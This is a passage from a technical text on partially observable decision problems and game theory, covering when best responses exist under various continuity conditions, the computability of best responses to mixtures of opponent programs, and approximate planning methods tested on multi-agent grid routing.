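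If a = 0, both types reply with 0, so she has to guess blindly and expects γ/2. Any a above 0, however small, reveals his type and earns γ − a. At γ = 0.9, a probe of 0.1 is worth 0.8, a probe of 0.01 is worth 0.89 and a probe of 0.001 is worth 0.899. The supremum is 0.9, but no probe attains it, because a smaller positive probe always does better and a probe of 0 earns only 0.45. Randomizing over probes doesn't help, since every probe earns less than 0.9.

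The proof for finite problems fails at the step where it picks the best action from a finite list. In the commitment game, the player had no optimal policy because she could always wait longer without losing anything. Here she can't postpone anything, but she can always make the probe smaller.

If b is her initial probability that he is a copier, the value is γ for every b from 0 to 1, but only a player who is already certain of his type can attain it, by not probing. The value function is constant, so its shape does not reveal this problem.

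### Noise restores a best response

Now suppose she reads his reply with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. Her signal is centred on a if he is a copier and on 0 if he is not. Her best guess is that he is a copier if the signal exceeds a/2, and she is right with probability Φ(a/2σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A probe of a is therefore worth

γΦ(a/2σ) − a.

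The slope of this expression is (γ/2σ)φ(a/2σ) − 1, where φ is the standard normal density. It falls as a rises, so the best probe is the one at which the slope is zero:

a = 2σ √(2 ln[γ/(2σ√(2π))]).

If σ exceeds γ/(2√(2π)), which is about 0.18 when γ = 0.9, the slope is negative from the start and she should not probe.

| Standard deviation σ | Best probe at γ = 0.9 | Chance of a correct guess | Value |
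|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 0.216 | 0.860 | 0.558 |
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.992 | 0.845 |
| 0.001 | 0.0064 | 0.9994 | 0.893 |
| 0 | none | – | 0.9 (not attained) |

As σ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the best probe shrinks in absolute size but grows from 2.2 to 6.4 standard deviations, so she becomes more certain of his type. The values converge to 0.9 and the probes to 0. The limiting policy of the noisy games therefore does not probe, and it earns only half the supremum in the exact game.

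If the error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, rather than normal, her chance of guessing correctly is 1/2 + 2.5a for probes up to 0.2. Each extra unit of probe then adds 2.25 to her expected discounted prize and costs 1, so she should choose 0.2, the smallest probe that always reveals his type. This earns 0.7. But if the error is always −0.1 or 0.1, there is again no best response, because an arbitrarily small probe reveals his type. For example, a probe of 0.001 produces a signal of −0.099 or 0.101 from a copier and −0.1 or 0.1 from anyone else.

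### Two kinds of continuity

These cases differ in how the distribution of signals changes with a. The distribution is *weakly continuous* in a if a small change in a changes the expected value of every bounded continuous function of the signal only slightly. The exact game has this property. A copier always replies to a with a, so the expected value of a continuous function f is f(a), which tends to f(0) as a tends to 0.

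The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The signals are *continuous in total variation* if a small change in a moves the signal distribution only a small distance. In the exact game, a copier's reply is 0 with probability 1 if a = 0, and with probability 0 if a is positive, so the distance between the reply distributions with and without a probe is 1 however small the probe is.

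Weak continuity is too weak here because signals of 0 and 0.001 are close together as numbers but lead to opposite beliefs. Total variation is exactly what matters for guessing. Suppose she guesses "copier" when the signal falls in some set B, and let Q₁(B) and Q₀(B) be the probabilities of this with a copier and a non-copier. Her chance of being right is

½Q₁(B) + ½(1 − Q₀(B)) = ½ + ½[Q₁(B) − Q₀(B)].

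With the best choice of B, the difference in brackets is the total variation distance d(a) between the two types' signal distributions. A probe is therefore worth γ(1 + d(a))/2 − a, whatever the noise. In the exact game, d jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a is positive. With normal noise, d(a) = 2Φ(a/2σ) − 1, which rises continuously from 0. The probe's value is then continuous in a, so it attains its maximum on a closed and bounded interval, and a best probe exists.

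### An opponent who insists on more than his cutoff

A best response can also fail to exist when the player has nothing to learn. Suppose she offers an opponent a share x of a prize worth 1, keeping 1 − x if he accepts and getting nothing if he refuses. She knows that he accepts only offers strictly above 0.3. The supremum of her payoff is 0.7, but she can't reach it, because he refuses an offer of exactly 0.3, and for any higher offer, a slightly lower one that he still accepts gives her more. If he also accepted 0.3, offering 0.3 would be optimal.

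Her payoff jumps at 0.3 in both versions, but only one of the jumps can prevent it from attaining a maximum. A payoff is *upper semicontinuous* if its value at a point is never below the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point. Such a payoff may jump up at a single point but not down, and it still attains its maximum on a closed and bounded interval. Her payoff is upper semicontinuous if the opponent accepts 0.3, but not if the opponent insists on more.

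The game's payoffs are continuous, and she gets 1 − x if he accepts. The jump comes from his strategy, which becomes part of her decision problem once it is fixed. If refusing would leave him with 0.3, he is indifferent about an offer of 0.3, so both acceptance rules are optimal for him after every offer. Only the rule that accepts 0.3 can be part of an equilibrium, since she has no best response to the rule that refuses it.

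The problem disappears if the uncertainty about the cutoff is spread smoothly. If the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a single offer of x earns x(1 − x) on average, so she should offer 1/2. If he perceives offers with a normal error of standard deviation 0.05 and accepts whenever the offer seems above 0.3, her best offer is about 0.39, which earns 0.588 on average.

A best response may not exist even when she is unsure which of two definite cutoffs he uses. Suppose his cutoff is 0.3 or 0.6 with equal probability, he accepts an offer equal to his cutoff, and she makes an offer in each of two rounds for a new prize, with γ = 0.9. If she starts by offering 0.3, she learns his cutoff and expects 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.63) + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.845. Offering 0.6 in both rounds earns 0.76, so she should start low, although with a single round she should offer 0.6. If he instead insists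 on strictly more than his cutoff, 0.845 is still the supremum, but no policy attains it.

If currency has a smallest unit, the set of offers is finite and a best response must exist. With a unit of 0.01, she would offer 0.31 to the opponent known to insist on more than 0.3. Even when no best response exists, she loses very little in practice in any of these games, because an ε-optimal policy is always available. The lack of a best response matters more for equilibrium theory and for methods that compute a policy as the limit of solutions to simpler problems.

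### What the belief MDP needs

With general spaces of states, actions and signals, the next belief may have a continuous distribution. Write η(b, a) for the distribution of the next belief when the present belief is b and the player takes action a. The Bellman equation becomes

V(b) = sup_a { ρ(b, a) + γ E[V(b′)] }, with b′ drawn from η(b, a).

With finitely many actions, the supremum is a maximum at every belief, and a discounted problem with bounded payoffs has a stationary optimal policy even when the types and signals are continuous. With infinitely many actions, the expression in braces should be at least upper semicontinuous in a.

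The usual way to ensure this is to require η to be weakly continuous in the belief and the action. Suppose also that the set of actions is compact and the expected payoff ρ is bounded and continuous. With no rounds left, the player's value function is V₀ = 0, which is continuous. If V_n, the value with n rounds left, is continuous, then so is E[V_n(b′)] as a function of b and a, by weak continuity of η. The expression in braces is then continuous, so some action attains its maximum, and the maximum, V_{n+1}, is a continuous function of b. With discounting, the functions V_n converge uniformly to V, so V is continuous and some action attains the maximum in the Bellman equation at every belief. By a selection theorem, the player can choose these actions so that the resulting policy has a well-defined expected payoff.

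In the probing game, the value at the guessing stage is the continuous function max(b, 1 − b). After any positive probe, the next belief is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected value is 1. After a probe of 0, the belief stays at 1/2, so the expected value is 1/2. Thus η is not weakly continuous at a = 0, even though the signal distribution is.

### Conditions on costs and actions

Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2014), in *Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, give existence results that allow unbounded costs and non-compact action sets. The results cover discounted costs that are bounded below, and nonnegative total costs with or without discounting. A player who maximises payoffs can use the discounted result by treating a payoff of r as a cost of −r, provided her payoffs are bounded above. The undiscounted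 result doesn't extend to nonnegative rewards; the earlier commitment game is a counterexample.

Their condition on costs, called *K-inf-compactness*, has two parts. First, the cost must be lower semicontinuous, which is the same as requiring payoffs to be upper semicontinuous. Second, if a sequence of states converges and the costs of a sequence of actions in those states stay bounded, the actions must have a limit point among the available actions. When costs are bounded, the second part amounts to requiring a compact set of actions. It also allows an unlimited range of actions if costs grow without bound as the actions become more extreme.

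The game with the opponent who insists on strictly more than his cutoff violates the first part. The probing game satisfies both parts, and would still do so if she could choose any probe from 0 upwards, because large probes cost too much. If the rules allowed only positive probes, η would be continuous on the remaining actions, since every positive probe reveals the type. But the second part would fail, because smaller and smaller probes would have bounded costs and no limit among the allowed actions. Removing the discontinuity at 0 therefore doesn't create a best response.

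Feinberg and colleagues prove that the belief MDP inherits the condition on costs from the original problem, so we only need to check that η is weakly continuous. If it is, a stationary optimal policy exists, the Bellman equation holds with a minimum, and value iteration starting from zero converges to the value.

### Continuous signals: the condition of Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky

By the main theorem in the same paper, η is weakly continuous if the transition probabilities are weakly continuous in the state and action, and the signal probabilities are continuous in total variation in the new state and action. We call these two assumptions the *signal condition*. If a small change in the action barely changes the probability of any event, it barely changes the probabilities of the events that lead to any given range of beliefs, so the distribution of the next belief changes only slightly.

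The condition is easy to check in many models. Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2018), in *Weak Feller Property of Non-linear Filters*, note that transitions are weakly continuous if the next state is a continuous function of the present state and action for each value of the noise. Signals are continuous in total variation if they are a continuous function of the state and action plus noise with a continuous density. This follows from Scheffé's lemma, by which probability densities that converge at every point also converge in total variation. The probing game with normal noise therefore satisfies the signal condition for every σ above zero.

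If there are finitely or countably many signals, it is enough that each signal's probability varies continuously. The belief after a particular signal may still jump. In an example from Feinberg and colleagues, an unchanging state is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the action a lies between −1 and 1, and there are two signals. For negative a, one signal has probability |a| in state 1 and a² in state 2. For positive a, these probabilities are swapped. After this signal, the belief in state 1 is 1/(1 + |a|) for negative a and a/(1 + a) for positive a. It therefore tends to 1 as a approaches 0 from below and to 0 from above.

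This jump is harmless because the probability of the signal, (|a| + a²)/2, tends to zero at the same point. In the exact probing game, the belief after a reply of 0 also jumps, from 0 for positive a to 1/2 at a = 0, but that reply always has probability at least 1/2. Hernández-Lerma's earlier existence conditions required the belief to vary continuously with the previous belief, the action and the signal, and so excluded even the harmless case.

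### A counterexample with finer and finer stripes

Feinberg and colleagues show by example that the theorem's continuity assumption cannot be weakened to *setwise* continuity. Setwise continuity requires the probability of each event to vary continuously, but without a common bound for all events. It is stronger than weak continuity and weaker than continuity in total variation.

The state is again 1 or 2, with equal probability, and never changes. The available actions are 0 and 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on, which form a compact set. In state 1, the signal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the player does. In state 2, it is also uniform if she chooses 0, but if she chooses 1/n, the interval is divided into 2ⁿ equal stripes and the signal falls only in every second stripe, with twice the usual density.

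As n grows, the stripes become so fine that any fixed interval contains almost equal amounts of both kinds. The probability that the signal falls in the interval tends to the interval's length, and the same is true of any other fixed event. But the event that the signal falls in an occupied stripe changes with n. It always has probability 1 in state 2 and 1/2 in state 1, so the total variation distance stays at 1/2.

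A player who knows the action knows where the stripes are. With probability 1/4, the signal falls in an empty stripe and reveals that the state is 1. Otherwise, her belief in state 2 rises to 2/3. These probabilities are the same for every n, but she learns nothing if she chooses 0. We can add the payoffs of the probing game, so that action 1/n reduces her payoff by 1/n and a correct guess in the next round earns 1. She guesses correctly with probability 3/4, so her expected payoff is 0.75γ − 1/n, and again no action attains the supremum.

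The paper also reports an earlier example by Huizhen Yu that is very similar to the probing game. In one state, the signal is always 0. In the other, it is uniformly distributed between 0 and a, where a is the player's action. Any positive a reveals the state with probability 1, and a = 0 reveals nothing. The signals are weakly continuous but not setwise continuous, because in the second state the probability of a signal of exactly 0 jumps from 0 to 1 when a reaches 0.

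### Continuous transitions: the condition of Kara, Saldi and Yüksel

Kara and colleagues prove that η is also weakly continuous if the transitions are continuous in total variation and the action affects the signal only through the new state. We can call this the *transition condition*. It does not restrict how the signal depends on the state. Suppose, for example, that an opponent's hidden strength changes each round by an amount that depends continuously on the player's action, plus normally distributed noise, and that the player sees only whether the strength exceeds some level. The signal jumps as the strength passes that level, which violates the signal condition, but the transition condition holds.

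It works because a fixed observation model cannot make two distributions of the hidden state easier to tell apart. So if a small change in the action hardly changes the probability of any event involving the next state, it also hardly changes the probability of any event involving that state and the signal together.

The probing game does not satisfy the requirement on transitions, even though the opponent's type never changes, because the signal aθ depends on the action. We can remove this dependence by including the opponent's reply in the hidden state, which becomes the pair (θ, aθ). The player sees the second component, so the signal depends only on the state. But this moves the discontinuity from the signal to the transition, which is no longer continuous in total variation because a copier moves to a different state for each a.

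When the state includes his reply, the signal condition holds if he copies her exactly and she misreads his reply, and the transition condition holds if he copies her imperfectly and she sees his reply exactly. If the normal error is the same in both cases, her signals have the same distribution, so the best probe is the same. If his reply has no later effects, it can be left out of the state, and both cases then satisfy the signal condition. But if he remembers his own replies and acts on them later, the state has to include them, and the distinction between the two conditions matters.

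Weak continuity of η helps with computation as well as existence. Kara and colleagues note that it allows finite models to approximate a discounted problem, yielding policies whose costs converge to the optimum. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) similarly relies on the signal condition to replace the continuum of beliefs with a finite set.

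### Semi-uniform Feller transitions

Weak continuity is an awkward property for POMDPs because it can be lost in the reduction to beliefs. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2019), in *A Class of Solvable Markov Decision Models with Incomplete Information*, announced a condition that survives the reduction. They consider models in which the state has a hidden part w and a visible part y, and the next pair (w′, y′) depends on the present pair and the action. The transitions are *semi-uniform Feller* if, for every bounded continuous function f of the hidden part, a small change in w, y or a has only a small effect on

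E[f(w′) · 1{y′ ∈ B}],

with the same bound for every set B of visible outcomes. Here 1{y′ ∈ B} is 1 if y′ is in B and 0 otherwise. The condition therefore combines weak continuity for what the player cannot see with continuity in total variation for what she can. (William Feller's name is attached to several continuity properties of Markov processes.)

The original model has this property if and only if its belief MDP, whose state is the belief together with the visible part, has it. The property makes the belief transitions weakly continuous, so a stationary optimal policy exists when the costs are suitable. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2022), in *Markov Decision Processes with Incomplete Information and Semi-Uniform Feller Transition Probabilities*, prove these results and show that the signal condition and the transition condition are both special cases. They also extend the transition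 condition to signals that depend on the action, if this dependence is continuous in total variation. If the signal depends on the state before the move instead of the state after it, the signal condition is equivalent to the semi-uniform Feller property.

A version of the theorem in the 2022 paper requires continuity only in the hidden part and the action, for each fixed value of the visible part, so payoffs and transitions may jump when the visible part changes. This is useful in games with visible deadlines or scores, where the rules may change abruptly, for example once a score passes a limit.

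In the exact probing game, suppose f(θ) = θ and B contains only the reply 0. Against a copier, the expectation above is 0 for every positive a and 1 for a = 0, so the semi-uniform Feller condition fails. The table shows whether this condition and the two special cases hold in several versions of the game, where the state includes the opponent's reply and γ = 0.9.

| Version of the probing game | Signal condition | Transition condition | Semi-uniform Feller | Best probe |
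|---|---|---|---|---|
| He copies exactly and she sees exactly | no | no | no | none |
| He copies exactly and she sees with normal error, σ = 0.1 | yes | no | yes | 0.216 |
| He copies with normal error, σ = 0.1, and she sees exactly | no | yes | yes | 0.216 |
| Exact, with probes in multiples of 0.01 | yes | yes | yes | 0.01 |
| Exact, with any probe from 0.05 to 1 | no | no | no | 0.05 |

The three conditions are sufficient for a best response but not necessary. The last version has a best response even though all three fail. A copier's reply still changes abruptly in total variation from one probe to the next, but every allowed probe reveals his type, so the distribution of her next belief about his type doesn't depend on which probe she chooses.

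According to Feinberg and colleagues, the Bellman equation still holds without continuity if costs are nonnegative, with an infimum in place of the minimum. But there may be no action that attains the infimum, and value iteration may converge to something other than the value. Only the first problem arises in the exact probing game, where the equation gives the correct supremum of 0.9 but no probe attains it.

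### Using the history instead of the belief

The conditions on signals exclude some problems that are easy to solve, such as Yüksel's example of a player who sees the state exactly. If the state is continuous, the distribution of this signal is only weakly continuous in the state, because the signals from two different states, however close, are at the greatest possible total variation distance. The signal condition therefore fails, and so does the transition condition if the transitions are only weakly continuous. But the problem is an ordinary MDP, and standard theorems show that it has an optimal policy when costs are bounded and continuous and the set of actions is compact.

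Yüksel also proposes an approach for long-run averages that can avoid this difficulty by using the whole history as the state instead of the belief. The history extends infinitely far into the past so that every state is the same kind of object. Two histories are close if their recent entries are close, and older entries count for less. For existence, the transitions and signals then need to be only weakly continuous, but regularity conditions related to *filter stability* must also hold. A belief process has filter stability if a player who starts with a wrong prior that doesn't rule out the truth eventually arrives at nearly the same beliefs as a player who started with the right one.

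The optimal policy is stationary in the history, meaning that it applies the same rule to the history in every round, but it may need the entire history. For discounted problems, Yüksel shows that policies using only a finite window of recent signals and actions can come close to the optimum. Old entries contribute little to the distance between histories, so dropping them changes the state only slightly. A player can therefore approximate the best response without computing beliefs.

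The exact probing game, with his reply included in the state, has weakly continuous transitions and signals, a compact set of actions and bounded, continuous costs. Since it has no optimal policy, it must violate the additional regularity conditions. Her belief does not depend continuously on the history. Suppose she chooses a probe of 1/n and sees a reply of either 0 or 1/n. As n grows, both histories converge to the one in which she chose 0 and saw 0. But a reply of 0 to the probe of 1/n makes her certain that he is not a copier, a reply of 1/n makes her certain that he is, and the limiting history leaves her at even odds. Filter stability also fails, because a player who never probes never revises her prior, even if it is wrong.

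## Playing a tournament against a known mix of programs: existence without computability

Suppose a player enters a tournament where the organisers draw her opponent at random from a published list of computer programs. She plays a whole match against it without being told which program it is, but she knows how each program works and how likely it is to be drawn. If she has finitely many actions and discounts her payoffs, she has a best response, because the problems with continuous actions don't arise. But nobody has shown that an algorithm can always find one, even when each program reacts only to the last few rounds.

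### A hidden program is a hidden context

A *contextual Markov decision process* is a list of MDPs with the same states and actions. One of them, called the context, is drawn at random at the start. The player always sees the state but never the context. If the state includes the last few rounds of play, a tournament match is a contextual MDP with the opposing program as the context. It is also a POMDP, by the reduction in Theorem 7 of *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*.

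Conversely, Theorem 8 of the same paper turns any contextual MDP into a match against an opponent drawn from a list of stationary strategies, which react only to the current state. The opponent's moves replace chance. In the simplest version, an opponent of type c makes move c in every round, and the rules then change the state as context c would.

This version has a gap because the paper assumes that players remember each other's moves, so the opponent's first move would reveal the context. Splitting each round into two stages closes the gap. The player acts first, and the opponent then names the next state, with type c naming each state as often as context c would produce it. She learns from his move only what she would have learned from the new state. If her payoffs also depend on the context and she observes them, he can name the payoff too.

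Theorem 9 combines the two reductions to show that computing a best response to a constant-memory strategy drawn at random from a list is as hard as solving contextual MDPs optimally.

### Where the conjecture comes in

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that solving infinite-horizon POMDPs optimally is undecidable. This doesn't settle the tournament problem, because Theorem 7 shows only that a match is a special case of a POMDP, and special cases can be easier. For example, MDPs are POMDPs with a visible state, and they are solvable in polynomial time.

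*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* fills the gap with what it calls a common conjecture, that neither contextual MDPs nor the broader class of problems with a partly visible state is significantly easier than POMDPs in general. The conjecture is easy to confirm for the broader class, because any POMDP belongs to it if the latest signal counts as the visible part of the state. The paper gives no proof for contextual MDPs, where the hidden context never changes, and says only that a mix of a few constant-memory strategies is "probably" enough to make the best response undecidable.

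There is some evidence against the conjecture when payoffs are not discounted. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, study a player maximising the probability of an event such as eventually reaching a goal. No algorithm can approximate the best probability for every finite POMDP, but they give an algorithm that does so whenever the only hidden fact is which environment was drawn, once, from a known list.

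Their algorithm relies on how beliefs about a fixed environment change. After enough actions whose effects differ between environments, the probability of at least one environment is very likely to be close to zero. The algorithm then drops that environment, which changes the value by no more than the environment's remaining probability. When only one environment remains, the problem is an ordinary MDP. The earlier commitment problem also has a fixed environment, so the algorithm can compute its value of 1 to any accuracy, even though no policy attains it.

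So a hidden fact that never changes makes some problems easier. The result does not settle the discounted case, because the value of any finite discounted POMDP can be approximated and only the exact solution is in doubt.

### Matches with a deadline

When a match has a fixed number of rounds, an algorithm can find the best response by backward induction, but it may take far too long. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving finite-horizon POMDPs is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists generally believe that none of them can be solved in polynomial time.

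Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, sketch the proof. Chance secretly draws one clause of a logical formula, and the player then assigns truth values to the variables without knowing which clause she has to satisfy. A small change turns this into a tournament. Take the formula

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y),

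and let there be three equally likely programs, one for each clause. The player chooses a truth value for x and then one for y. Each program declares her the winner as soon as her choices make its clause true.

If she makes x true, she beats the first program at once, but her choice of y can then satisfy only one of the other two clauses, so she wins with probability 2/3. If she makes x false and y true, she always wins. All the programs behave alike until they declare her the winner, and the match is then over, so she can't use what she learns about the clause from the declaration. She has to follow a single plan against all of them, and she can be certain of winning only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Deciding whether one exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

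If coin tosses set some of the variables and she sees the results, her later choices can depend on the earlier tosses. Deciding whether she can be certain of winning is then PSPACE-hard, even against simple programs that track only the round and the latest truth value. This result doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it also holds under discounting if the organisers pay the prize at a fixed date.

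A player may know the list of programs but not the odds of meeting each one, and want the best guarantee against whichever she meets. Bovy and colleagues cite a proof that this worst-case problem is also PSPACE-complete. They show that some optimal policy randomises over at most as many deterministic policies as there are programs on the list. Randomising can be essential, for example when one program always shows heads, another always shows tails, and she has a single guess. Tossing a coin gives her a probability of 1/2 of being right against either program, while any fixed guess is always wrong against one of them.

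### Approximating a value that no algorithm can compute exactly

Bovy and colleagues also cite Madani, Hanks and Condon's undecidability result for discounted infinite-horizon POMDPs. But a player can still approximate the value of such a problem to any accuracy by ignoring rounds far enough in the future. If each round's payoff lies between 0 and 1, everything after the first N rounds is worth at most γᴺ/(1 − γ). She can therefore solve the N-round problem exactly, follow that solution for N rounds and play arbitrarily afterward, losing at most this amount.

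The two results are compatible because the undecidable question is whether the value reaches some exact number, such as 7.2. If the value is 7.3, she can confirm that it is above 7.2 by approximating it closely enough. If it is exactly 7.2, no approximation can rule out a slightly lower value. A similar difficulty arises when two first actions are equally good. She can always compute an ε-optimal policy, but she may never be able to confirm that it is optimal.

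The approximation can also take a great deal of computation. At γ = 0.9, an error of at most 0.01 requires 66 rounds, and with two actions and two signals there are about 5 × 10³⁹ histories of that length. At γ = 0.99, it requires 917 rounds. Tracking beliefs instead of histories often reduces the computation considerably, because many histories lead to the same belief.

### From automata to unrestricted programs

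A computer can find a best response to a single known finite automaton in polynomial time, because the automaton's states can serve as the states of an MDP. The best response is an automaton with no more states than the original. With several opponents, the number of joint states grows exponentially, so ten automata with four states each have over a million. In 1988, Gilboa studied how the number of players affects the difficulty of finding best-response automata. Ben-Porath's *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games with mixed strategies* (1990) is about an opponent who chooses among automata at random. The random choice makes the problem hard for the same reason as in the clause game, where automata that count the rounds can replace the programs.

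Some computer programs have no computable best response, even when the player knows exactly which program she faces. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* credits this result to Knoblauch (1994) and to Nachbar and Zame (1996), whose paper is about discounted games.

A simple example shows how this can happen. The opponent tosses a coin until it comes up heads and lets the player see the tosses. If this takes n tosses, he asks her to guess whether the n-th program in some fixed numbering of all programs outputs 0 or 1. He then runs that program, one step per round, and pays her 1 if it stops with the output she guessed. Even a very late prize has some discounted value, so a best response must guess correctly for every program that stops with output 0 or 1.

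No computable rule can do this. For any such rule, someone could write a program that computes the rule's answer for the program's own number and then outputs the other digit. The rule is wrong about this program, and the opponent picks the program's number with positive probability. But the player can still get close to the best possible payoff. She can run the n-th program for N steps before answering, give its output if it has stopped, and guess otherwise. Her payoff is then at most γᴺ below the best possible.

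### Freezing the belief and averaging the solutions

Because exact solutions are hard to compute, most practical methods simplify their model of what the player will learn. Planning with a frozen belief, as in the prisoner's dilemma and the partner game, ignores all later learning.

Another approximation, *QMDP*, has the opposite flaw. For each type of opponent, the player calculates the value each action would have if she knew the type. She then averages these values over her current belief and picks the action with the highest average. In effect, she assumes that the next round will reveal the type whatever she does now, so she never chooses an action for the information it would give her.

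The two methods can be compared in three of the earlier games, at γ = 0.9.

| Game | Optimal | Frozen belief | QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger or constant defection: cooperate if the chance of grim trigger is at least | 0.059 | 0.385 | 0.059 |
| Partner of unknown trustworthiness: engage if belief is at least | 0.160 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left or right: commit when signals for one side lead by | 1 | 0 | 2 |

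In the prisoner's dilemma, QMDP gives the correct threshold because one round of cooperation reveals the opponent's type, and after a defection the type no longer matters. With the partner of unknown trustworthiness, only engaging provides information, and a player using either method won't take a loss to get it. In the commitment problem, the player with a frozen belief sees no reason to wait, so she guesses immediately and earns 0.5. The QMDP player waits too long because she expects certainty in the next round, but she still earns 0.700, close to the optimal 0.720.

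### Looking ahead

*Tree search* lets the player choose how far ahead to plan. In Zhu and Lin's framework, she considers every course of play over the next n rounds, updating her belief along each one. She then looks m rounds further with her belief frozen and estimates the value of each position she reaches. An unlimited n gives the exact solution, n = 0 with an unlimited m gives the frozen-belief method, and n = m = 0 with the averaged values as estimates gives QMDP. Each round of lookahead with updated beliefs multiplies the largest possible error in the estimates by γ.

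At high discount factors this improvement is slow. With the partner of unknown trustworthiness and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.407 when looking two rounds ahead, 0.351 with three rounds and 0.315 with four, which is still far above the correct 0.160. Using the averaged values for the later rounds doesn't change these numbers, because it adds the same amount to every plan.

The search soon becomes too large. By Zhu and Lin's formula, with five moves per player and three opponents who each have 85 possible types, looking one round ahead involves about 384 million combinations. *Monte Carlo tree search* therefore samples the opponents' types and moves and mostly explores the actions that look promising.

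Oliehoek and Amato, in *Best Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty*, use this kind of search when the player has no list of programs. They add to the hidden state a count of how often each state and action has led to each next state and signal. The counts combine what she knows about the rules with what she knows about the other players, so she needs no separate model of their strategies. The number of possible states becomes infinite, so they sample. They also warn that her belief about the counts may not settle on the truth, since she never sees the hidden states directly.

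### Remembering only recent rounds

A player can also save effort by keeping only the last N rounds of signals and actions. She assumes some fixed belief at the start of this window and updates from there. There are finitely many possible windows, so her policy is a finite table, but it ignores all older evidence.

Older evidence matters little if the hidden state changes often enough. Kara and Yüksel give a condition in terms of

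α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_Q).

Here δ_Q is the overlap between signals, called δ in the condition for long-run averages, and δ_T is the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from two different present states. If a player starts from a wrong belief that doesn't rule out the truth, her expected error after each round is at most α times the previous error. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in her belief and the correct one, so it is at most 2. If α is below 1, the expected error after a window of N rounds is therefore at most 2αᴺ.

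This gives a bound on her loss. If payoffs are at most M in absolute value, an error of e in her belief changes the value of any plan by at most eM/(1 − γ), so choosing an action for the wrong belief costs at most twice that. Adding up the discounted losses over all rounds gives

total loss ≤ 4Mαᴺ/(1 − γ)².

For the earlier partner whose type can switch between rounds, a switching probability of 0.3 gives δ_T = 0.6. With δ_Q = 0.4 as before, α = 0.64. At γ = 0.9 and M = 1, she loses at most about 0.05 by using a window of 20 rounds.

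In the tournament the opponent's program never changes, so δ_T = 0. Then α is at least 1 and the bound is useless, but a window may still work well. Against the earlier opponent who favours either heads or tails by 60 to 40, a player who remembers every round is eventually right 60 per cent of the time, while one who remembers only the last 25 rounds is right about 57 per cent.

Forgetting has a different effect when staying out yields no information. After N rounds away from a partner, the player's window is empty and her belief returns to its starting level. If that level is high enough for her to engage, she never abandons a trustworthy partner for good, but she also keeps returning to an untrustworthy one.

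### Thirteen planners on a grid

Zhu and Lin tested 13 planning methods on a route-planning task in which each agent on a grid has to reach its own goal without hitting another agent. The planner controls one agent and sees where all the others are, but doesn't know their goals. It treats each possible goal as a type and assumes the others follow shortest paths with a little randomness. The largest test had 50 agents on a 32 × 32 map, with 818 possible types for each opponent and about 10¹⁴⁵ states.

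The opponents came in three groups. The "rational" group mostly headed for their goals, the "malicious" group sometimes chased the planner's agent, and in self-play every agent used the same planner. The score is the average route length, counting any collision as the longest route allowed, so lower is better. A dash means the method was computationally infeasible.

| Agents and map | Opponents | Ignore the others | Enhanced safe rule | Frozen belief, replanned | Exhaustive tree search | Monte Carlo tree search |
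|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, on 8 × 8 | rational | 7.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 2, on 8 × 8 | malicious | 12.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 4, on 12 × 12 | rational | 13.4 | 8.4 | – | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 4, on 12 × 12 | malicious | 20.9 | 11.8 | – | 13.7 | 18.5 |
| 20, on 18 × 18 | rational | 88.5 | 35.5 | – | – | 56.0 |
| 20, on 18 × 18 | malicious | 96.3 | 40.6 | – | – | 64.0 |
| 50, on 32 × 32 | rational | 182.0 | 74.6 | – | – | 119.3 |
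| 50, on 32 × 32 | malicious | 193.7 | 79.8 | – | – | 132.9 |

The tree searches in the table estimate positions by computing collision-free routes for all the agents, given a guess at their goals. The much simpler safe rule excludes any move that could cause a collision, depending on what the others do next, then takes the remaining move that brings the agent closest to its goal. The enhanced version also treats an agent that hasn't moved for a long time as an obstacle and plans a route around it.

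With two agents on the small map, the three best methods against rational opponents differ by no more than sampling error. With 20 or 50 agents, the enhanced safe rule is clearly better than Monte Carlo tree search, which can't sample enough of the possibilities in the time available. But when all 50 agents used the same method, the enhancement made the result worse, with a score of 209.2 compared with 76.7 for the plain safe rule.

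Updating the belief helped only when the planner's list of types was roughly right. On the small map, updating improved the score against rational opponents from 6.6 with a frozen belief to 4.8. It made almost no difference against malicious opponents, whose chasing was not among the types considered. The safe rule doesn't depend on beliefs about goals, which probably explains why it performed so well against malicious opponents.

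None of the 13 methods computes an exact best response, so the experiment doesn't show how far the approximations fall short of one. Zhu and Lin ran an exact POMDP solver only in small case studies. In one, on a 3 × 3 map with a single opponent, the exact plan took five steps, QMDP took six and the frozen-belief methods took seven.

### Opponents of unknown sophistication

A list of opponents may also come from a theory of how people reason. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player follows some simple rule, and a player at each higher level uses a best response to the level just below. A player who doesn't know her opponent's level could estimate it and play one level higher.

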